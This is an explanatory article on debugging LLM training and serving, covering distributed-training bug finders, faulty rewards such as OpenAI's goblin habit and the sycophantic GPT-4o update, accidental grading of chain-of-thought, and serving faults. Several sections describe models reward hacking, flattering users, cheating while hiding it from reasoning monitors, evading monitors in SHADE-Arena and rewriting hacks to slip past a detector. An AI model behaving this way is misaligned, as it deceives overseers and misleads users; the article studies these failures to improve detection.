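This is a poor result, especially because Jahan had kept only faults that clearly changed the network's accuracy over 15 training runs. Even so, for some kinds of fault, such as a change of optimiser, the typical loss curve was almost the same as in a correct run. But she presents the classifier as a starting point and did not tune it. The dataset also leaves out faulty training data and transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, so we can't tell from it how well the approach would work on a model like BLOOM.

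### Comparing a run with a trusted reference

Another way to find a bug is to do the same computation in a simpler program and compare the results. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training on several GPUs, where much of the difficulty lies in splitting the work and combining the results. It runs one training step on a single GPU, then the same step on several. It reassembles the pieces from the multi-GPU run and compares the two runs' gradients, updated parameters and the values passed between parts of the model.

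The values won't match exactly even if the code is correct, because splitting a sum among GPUs changes the rounding. TTrace estimates how much difference to expect by running the single-GPU version twice, the second time with a tiny random change $\Delta X$ to the input $X$. The change is about as large as the format's relative rounding error $\varepsilon$, which is just under 1% in BF16, a common 16-bit format. If $F$ is a value in the single-GPU version and $H$ the corresponding value in the distributed one, TTrace suspects a bug when

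$$\frac{\lVert H(X)-F(X)\rVert}{\lVert F(X)\rVert}\;\gg\;\frac{\lVert F(X+\Delta X)-F(X)\rVert}{\lVert F(X)\rVert}.$$

This works if the layers don't greatly amplify small changes. Jiang, Fu and colleagues show that the expected rounding error in the model's output then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. With up to 128 layers, they measured rounding errors of around $\varepsilon$, while the two bugs they plotted caused errors of around $100\varepsilon$.

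An early error also changes everything computed from it, which makes its source hard to find. TTrace therefore has a second mode that gives each part of the model the same input in both versions, so an error in one part can't reach the next.

TTrace found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework from Nvidia, and a related library. One of the known bugs made the model look up the wrong word embeddings. TTrace found it in 54 seconds, whereas the loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to deviate by 3% from the correct one.

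The method has two main weaknesses. The reference has to fit on one GPU, so engineers usually have to test a smaller model than the one they want to train. It also misses errors smaller than the expected rounding. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of TTrace on 20 faults from ByteDance's production runs, and it flagged 11. TTrace competes with their own tool, and they had to supply a different reference because most of the faulty jobs had no single-GPU version.

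OpGuard makes two runs repeatable, much as ByteDance's search for defective GPUs does, and looks for the first operation whose results differ by even one bit, so it needs no threshold. In its usual mode, training takes about 1.25 to 1.45 times as long, so engineers use it mainly after something has gone wrong.

Certain rare patterns of tokens in a batch triggered one of the faults that OpGuard located. They could cause parallel calculations on a GPU to interfere with each other and corrupt a few rows of the embedding table. At the first affected step, the loss changed by only about 0.00001. Engineers spent five days on the problem without finding the cause. When the problem recurred, they used OpGuard and found the cause in about 15 minutes. The faulty code had been in PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, for seven years.

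A less demanding option is to use the previous version of the code as the reference. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) maintains its own version of a public training library and merged changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. Before using each new version, its engineers run 50 repeatable steps and require the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use to match the previous results exactly. This catches accidental changes early, but a bug triggered only by a rare batch will probably not appear in 50 steps.

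### Mistakes that pass every check

A comparison can't reveal a fault that is also in the reference. If the single-GPU program and the distributed one use the same faulty function to prepare the data, their results will agree. TrainCheck could turn a mistake into a rule if all its example programs contained it, and would then raise an alarm when a correct program broke that rule.

These tools also cannot detect a bad instruction that the code carries out correctly. Suppose a team decides to train an assistant on users' messages as well as on the replies, and the assistant picks up abusive language from the users. The code does what the team wrote, so no rule is violated and every comparison matches. In a less harmful case at ByteDance, two training frameworks used different rules for which tokens count towards the loss. Zhou and colleagues could locate the difference with OpGuard, but only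 someone who knows what the model is supposed to learn can decide which rule is right.

Wrong labels, like those in the OLMo 2 preference pairs that favoured a harmful reply, are just as hard for these tools to find. When the training software works correctly, training on such a pair makes harmful replies more likely, and this happens on every GPU. An engineer has to look for such errors in the data itself or in the behaviour of the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the code that calculates the reward can likewise run correctly and still reward the wrong thing.

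## Faulty reward signals that teach the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, whether or not the developers meant to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward code had no bug, but running right and looking for the coin earned the same reward in training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the scores which one the agent had learned.

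In a language model, an unwanted habit can start with a small preference in the scores. Suppose that a share $p_0$ of replies contains some feature, such as a favourite word, and that replies with the feature earn slightly more reward on average. In a simplified model of training, the share $p_n$ after $n$ updates follows

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{n\eta\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra reward and $\eta$ is the strength of each update. If the feature starts in 1% of replies and $\eta\Delta$ is 0.05, it reaches 11% after 50 updates and 60% after 100. Real training is messier, because other rewards may push the other way. But a preference too small to notice in any single score can still grow into a habit.

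A habit learned from a faulty reward can appear in situations where nobody rewarded it. The same parameters produce all of a model's replies, so a habit learned with one system prompt may carry over to others. Developers also train new models on the replies of older ones, which can pass the habit on.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The best-documented example is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

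Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response elsewhere. A general internet trend would have spread them more evenly. This narrowed the search but didn't show that training was at fault, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have produced the goblins by itself.

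OpenAI then used Codex to examine replies produced during reinforcement learning. It compared replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because some tasks may receive higher rewards than others, whatever words the replies use. Suppose a reward gives every fantasy story 0.9 and every tax answer 0.5, and goblins appear in 80 of 100 stories and 10 of 100 tax answers. The replies with goblins would average 0.86 and the others 0.57, even though mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward.

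The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored replies that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That percentage doesn't show how large the preference was, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. Even with so few datasets, a reward with no preference would favour the creatures in at least 16 of them only about 1.3% of the time.

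A reply that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of a playful style. OpenAI could separate them by replacing only the word and scoring the reply again.

OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training to find out why they also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only to replies with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. Some of the model's replies then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of these were legitimate.

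OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to avoid mentioning these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction.

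OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the suspect reward, which would have been the most direct test of whether it caused the habit. Still, the concentration in one personality, the matched scores and the rise during training all fit that explanation. The investigation was also easier than most because software can count a word, and many harmful habits have no such marker.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

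On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, for example about mental health. It didn't publish a failure rate or count any resulting harm.

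The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

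A made-up example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Let $r_m$ be the main reward, $r_u$ the reward from user ratings and $w$ the weight on those ratings:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_m + w\,r_u$$

An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward gives user ratings a weight of $w$ and the main reward a weight of $1 - w$. The honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 when $w = 0.2$, but the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65 when $w = 0.5$. The preference switches at $w = 1/3$ even though the individual scores stay the same, so an engineer who inspected each reward separately would not see the change.

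OpenAI's checks before the release gave mostly good results. The standard tests did not track sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too.

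Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released it anyway because signals from users were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics are good.

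The rollback removed the problem without isolating its cause. OpenAI tests changes separately before combining them, but separate tests can't reveal a fault that only appears when two changes are combined. Training every combination of three suspected changes would take eight runs. Leaving out one change at a time would take fewer runs to begin with, three in addition to the full version. OpenAI's accounts don't include such a comparison, so the thumbs-up reward's contribution to the problem is unknown.

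### Why grading a model's reasoning can backfire

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read this text to detect misbehaviour, because a model that plans to cheat on a task will sometimes write that down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

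Developers can accidentally train away evidence that would help them detect unsafe behaviour. Suppose an agent can cheat on a coding task in a way that the finished code doesn't reveal. The table shows made-up average rewards for three kinds of behaviour.

| What the agent does | Grader checks only the result | Grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and succeeds 30% of the time | 0.3 | 0.3 |
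| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

If the grader checks only the result, the agent learns to cheat but has no incentive to leave the cheating out of its reasoning. A monitor can still find the problem, so the developer can repair the task. If the grader also checks the reasoning, the agent gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it there. The agent might instead learn to be honest, but in this example honesty gets much less reward.

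This can happen, at least in research models. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with a model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after training against a monitor, and with two others whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. All three became easier to monitor after further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. It is unclear whether this would repair a large commercial model.

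### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought hidden from its graders, but an error exposed it during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's risk report on the model says that reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for them.

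There had been similar cases before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid it. Redwood praised Anthropic for reporting the mistakes but thought its processes were not reliable enough for more dangerous models.

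Letting a grader see the model's reasoning does no harm if the reasoning never changes the reward. In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that this was probably the case here, since a grader for office work only needs to know whether the model completed the task. Another replied that graders often also receive general rules of conduct, and might mark down a model that writes about cheating. Anthropic's report partly supports this reply, because the code with access to the reasoning in some cases included preference models, which score how good a reply is. The reasoning could easily have affected those scores.

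Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt the model's maths results, so the model wasn't hiding a code in the exact wording, but it could still have left things out. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The increase could come from the exposed reasoning, greater general ability or something else in the training.

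### OpenAI's scan of past runs

An earlier Redwood Research post had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the mistake of training on the chain of thought. OpenAI then built software to detect such training, ran it on past training runs and found that graders had read the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did little damage. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of the model's attempts at tasks).

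OpenAI first checked whether access to the reasoning changed the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. OpenAI also measured how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning, and this score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on this score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

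In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning and found that various amounts of training weren't enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The rest of his concern was about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, which could easily hide a 1% effect caused by a grader reading the reasoning.

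He described a case that would fit all the published evidence. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. They would make up

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$$

of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore the monitoring score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed this kind of statement at perhaps 3%. He thought that the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but that OpenAI might have lost early evidence of a bad goal.

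The amount of training matters, but OpenAI keeps it secret. Redwood guesses that the run could have covered ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, the model would still have trained on 1.5 billion tokens with the wrong reward. The reviewer also noted that the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of publishing only favourable results.

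The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This is mildly reassuring, because a model this bad at controlling its reasoning would presumably struggle to hide a plan on purpose. But it could still have learned from the rewards to leave certain subjects out of its reasoning, since that takes no deliberate control.

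Newer models are much better at it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, when reasoning for about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The report does not link the increase to accidental grading. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase this kind of control, and it predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable. The study that The Decoder described found the opposite effect for reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, so the type of training probably matters.

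Preventing graders from reading the reasoning may therefore not be enough. Redwood points out that rewards for the final output can also change the reasoning, and that new models can inherit uninformative reasoning from the older models whose outputs they train on. GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins in the same way.

### Checking what the graders see and reward

A simple check is to read exactly what the graders receive. Redwood suggests looking at 100 random inputs. The table shows how well this would work for the three known exposure rates, assuming the person checking recognises a chain of thought and knows it shouldn't be there.

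| Share of samples exposed | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

An engineer could have found the Mythos error in an afternoon. Finding the rarest error requires software that searches every input, or extra samples from the tasks and stages that matter most, such as the end of training. These checks work best before the run starts, when the engineer can still fix the task.

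Software can also test whether the reasoning affects the reward. Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a random trajectory and scoring it again. If the reward changes more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the reasoning is affecting the grade. Swapping one harmless chain of thought for another would not reveal a grader that reacts only to admissions of cheating, so some of the edits should add a sentence in which the model admits to cheating.

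The same test works for the final reply. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have taken honest replies, had a model make them more flattering without changing the facts, and compared the total rewards for the two versions. Someone would have had to suspect flattery first. OpenAI also had to suspect a particular word before it could compare goblin replies, and it did so only because a researcher had noticed a few goblins and asked about them.

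A broader search covers reward hacks, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Anthropic has a software monitor that reads training episodes to find them, and tested it on realistic examples. It detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe. The hacks it missed included doing only the part of a task that the grader would check, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. When Mythos Preview rewrote detectable hacks to make them less obvious, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below the threshold for a severe rating. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

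Old training runs are worth auditing because faults can go unnoticed through several releases. These audits require the developer to keep the graders' inputs and scores, and a record of which models' replies went into which later datasets. Without that record, an engineer who finds a faulty reward can remove it from the next run but can't tell which existing datasets already contain the behaviour it taught.

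## Faults in live service that evaluations miss

A correctly trained model can still give users bad answers, because every request and response passes through other software. When a user sends a question, the application adds a system prompt and settings, such as how long the model should reason. A load balancer then picks one of many servers. The server may reuse stored results from earlier in the conversation (caching). It runs the model on one of several types of chip, using code compiled for that chip, and sampling code picks each token. A fault in any of these steps can affect only some requests. A developer who tests the model on separate servers may never run the faulty step.

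Anthropic has published two detailed investigations of such faults, one in September 2025 and one in April 2026.

### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August. These servers were configured for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens. The trigger was therefore a short request reaching the wrong server, whatever the request was about. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

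About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even if the misrouting rate had stayed at 0.8%, a user who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of this. But the requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the previous message. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers, while colleagues with the same prompts saw nothing wrong. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared, and finished on 18 September.

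The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Opus 4.1 recovered sooner, after 56.5 hours, according to a status notice that Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

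The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. To save time, the sampling code used an approximate method to find the likeliest tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled code sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the likeliest token could drop out. In the toy support agent, that token stands for looking up the order and has a probability of 63.7%. Without it, the other three tokens share the whole probability, and wrongful denials rise from 1.9% to

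$$\frac{1.9}{20.2+14.2+1.9}\approx 5.2\%.$$

An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added the workaround. Its engineers later traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

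The fault's effects depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance's engineers had the same trouble with defective GPUs. Anthropic's engineers eventually reduced the fault to a small program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor but wrong ones on a TPU. They confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5, which they rolled back on 4 September, about nine days after the faulty release. They rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September because users had reported matching symptoms. They also rolled back Sonnet 4, although they never reproduced the fault on it. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

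Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to a small group did not catch the faults. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token mid-answer may not change the score. The evaluations were also too noisy. Users had been complaining since early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation until late in the month. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

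InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one function at a time. His criticism of the sampling code is fair, because a test can easily check whether a function returns the largest of a set of numbers. But a unit test would have missed the fault unless it covered the affected batch sizes.

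### A default, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software.

| Change | Trigger | Why tests missed it | How Anthropic isolated it | Time live |
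|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | Any session with the default setting | They showed a slight drop, which Anthropic accepted in return for shorter waits | Feedback from users | 34 days |
| Deletion of old reasoning to save computation | Resuming a session after more than an hour | Few sessions met the condition, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug | More than a week of debugging | 15 days |
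| Word limits in the system prompt | Coding with the new prompt | The evaluations covered too little | Removing lines one at a time and running more evaluations | 4 days |

The caching bug shows how a fault can depend on a conversation's history. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can build on it. Suppose a programmer returned from lunch to a session with eight turns. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and keep everything new, but it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later request. By the twelfth turn, the agent's edits were all still there but most of the reasoning behind them was gone, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.

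The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour can't trigger it. The deletions also made the cached results useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. Counting cache misses might have revealed the bug without anyone having to judge an answer.

Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but a test on one known bug doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

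The line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation had or how many combinations of lines and evaluations it tried. With enough combinations, a 3% drop will turn up by chance, although finding it in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in the old prompt might have found nothing.

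### When a serving fault is unsafe

All six of Anthropic's cases were quality faults. Bad code can cause harm if someone relies on it, but neither investigation shows that Claude became unsafe, for example by complying with harmful requests more often.

A fault in the same layers did produce harmful output at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. On 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code that prepares Grok's input, which brought outdated instructions back into use. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that these instructions made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones, and that it posted anti-Semitic remarks. xAI blamed the system prompt, not the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the change was live for 16 hours. Grok's posts were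 public, which probably helped people notice the fault quickly. Harmful answers in private conversations could continue for much longer.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

Suppose a fault lowers the success rate on a set of coding tasks from 80% to 77%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, and gives the old and new versions different tasks. Each group then needs

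$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.80\times0.20+0.77\times0.23]}{(0.80-0.77)^2}\approx 2{,}900$$

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks would usually miss the drop.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, describe a test of this kind from Amazon. It uses only the tasks whose result flips between the versions. If $b$ of $N$ tasks go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the measured drop is $(b-c)/N$. For two equally good versions its variance is $p/N$, where $p$ is the share of tasks that flip. With 10% flips, the team needs

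$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.10}{0.03^2}\approx 870$$

tasks, which it runs on both versions. About 87 of them would flip, typically 57 for the worse and 30 for the better, whereas an unchanged model would give a roughly even split. The saving depends on the flip rate. If success on every task were pure luck, about 34% of the results would flip and pairing would save nothing.

A model's results can flip without the model getting worse. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary variation between runs flipped 1.3% of the results. Switching to other GPUs or serving software, which should make no difference in theory, flipped up to 2.8%. Two ways of speeding up the model with 8-bit numbers each flipped about 9%, but only one lowered accuracy, by 0.79 percentage points.

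The researchers say their method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points, which they found in a larger model on about 20,000 tasks. Their three versions of the test gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6% for that drop, and they counted a drop as significant if any one of the three was below 5%. The evidence for such a small drop is therefore fairly weak.

A team can save more time by leaving out tasks that never flip. Of the 12,032 questions in the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 5,604 never changed their result in ten slightly randomised runs. Removing them shortened the test by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two real comparisons.

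### Staged releases and tests on every platform

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small group of users and extends it to everyone only if nothing looks wrong. Anthropic did this in 2025 and still missed the faults. It's hard to say how well the method works in general, because companies publish investigations of the faults it misses but rarely count those it catches.

The caching bug shows that a trial's length matters as well as its size. After the April investigation, Anthropic promised longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might make its models less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because one of the experiments that hid the caching bug ran only inside the company.

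Replaying past conversations before a release can measure the model's behaviour, but it won't find a routing error that starts weeks later. To find one, the operator has to keep testing the live servers. Anthropic announced continuous tests of its live servers in September 2025. If these tests call the API directly, they can't detect faults in the product around it, and all three of the later changes were in that product.

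*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) provides some evidence on testing each type of hardware. OpenAI engineers spent a week investigating complaints about Codex and found slightly worse results on some older machines, which they took out of service. They also compared versions of the Codex software and two months of prompt changes, and found no decline. They concluded that several small problems and changes in how people used Codex explained the complaints better than one large fault. Tibo doesn't say how much worse the older machines were.

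When a model fails a test on one platform, engineers still have to find the faulty component. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was nearly 30% less accurate on a common-sense benchmark when served with vLLM than when run with a reference program. Developers took three months to discover that a wrong setting had limited attention to nearby tokens in every layer, when the limit should have applied to only five of every six.

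*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. It uses an AI agent to match the components of the serving software with those of the reference, then runs both on a prompt that triggers the fault. To allow for rounding, Ekka divides each component's error by the error that rounding causes in the reference. Correct components stayed well below 1.5 on this measure, and faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to 1,093. Ekka identified the right component at the first attempt in 80% of trials on 17 real bugs, for less than $30 each. It needs a trusted reference and a prompt that reproduces the fault, so it would have been little help while Anthropic was still trying to reproduce its caching bug.

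### Comparing slices of live traffic

An average over all requests can hide a fault that affects only a few of them. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and succeed 60% of the time instead of 80%, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop by comparing two separate groups of tasks would take nearly a million tasks per group, whereas a team that tested the wrong servers separately would need about 80 per group.

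Operators can slice traffic by server type, software version, region, conversation length and other attributes, but they don't know in advance which slice contains the fault. Testing 200 healthy slices at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms. Dividing the 5% level by 200 prevents most of these and raises the number of tasks needed per group from about 80 to about 200, which is still a small test.

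OpenAI's engineers analysed real traffic too, by fitting models that predicted hourly user retention from hardware, software version, time of day and other features. The results gave some support to their suspicion of the older machines. Retention is a rough measure, because people also stop using a product for reasons unrelated to its answers. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty switches allow about $10^{18}$ combinations, so removing them makes a user's setup much easier to reproduce.

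An operator that knows which slice is bad can reroute its traffic before anyone finds the cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of production incidents, found that operators resolved many of them by rerouting traffic, rebalancing machines or adding capacity.

### Measuring quality without correct answers

Live requests don't come with correct answers, so operators often monitor substitutes, such as whether replies are coherent. These can miss a large drop in accuracy. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns of a conversation to 8% in turns 81 to 100. Meanwhile, its stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. None of the study's early-warning tests succeeded. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and others may behave differently,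 but operators should still use tasks with known answers to check that a substitute falls when accuracy does.

Customers can monitor a provider's models for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the probabilities returned each time. The researchers used it every hour for more than four months on 189 services from ten providers. In trials with known changes, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a method based on benchmark questions. Monitoring one model would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the benchmark method. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) deals with providers that return only text.

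Such a monitor can detect that a service has changed, but not whether its answers have got worse. It would also probably have missed the early routing error. It compares groups of 24 requests, and when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, only about 18% of such groups would contain at least one of them. The researchers could not verify their alarms on the real services because they had no record of changes to them.

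### User reports and privacy

User reports helped to uncover the faults in both of Anthropic's investigations, but they are hard to interpret one at a time. They are more useful when grouped by symptom and compared with the traffic. For example, one type of server might handle 2% of requests but account for ten of 100 reports about mixed languages. If the reports are independent, ten or more would come from that type of server by chance less than once in 20,000 times. Reports that Claude seems less intelligent are harder to group, because almost any fault could cause them.

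OpenAI's engineers changed the feedback command in Codex so they could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. This helped them link reports of answers that changed language mid-sentence to a sampling bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many real faults its analysis of user reports misses.

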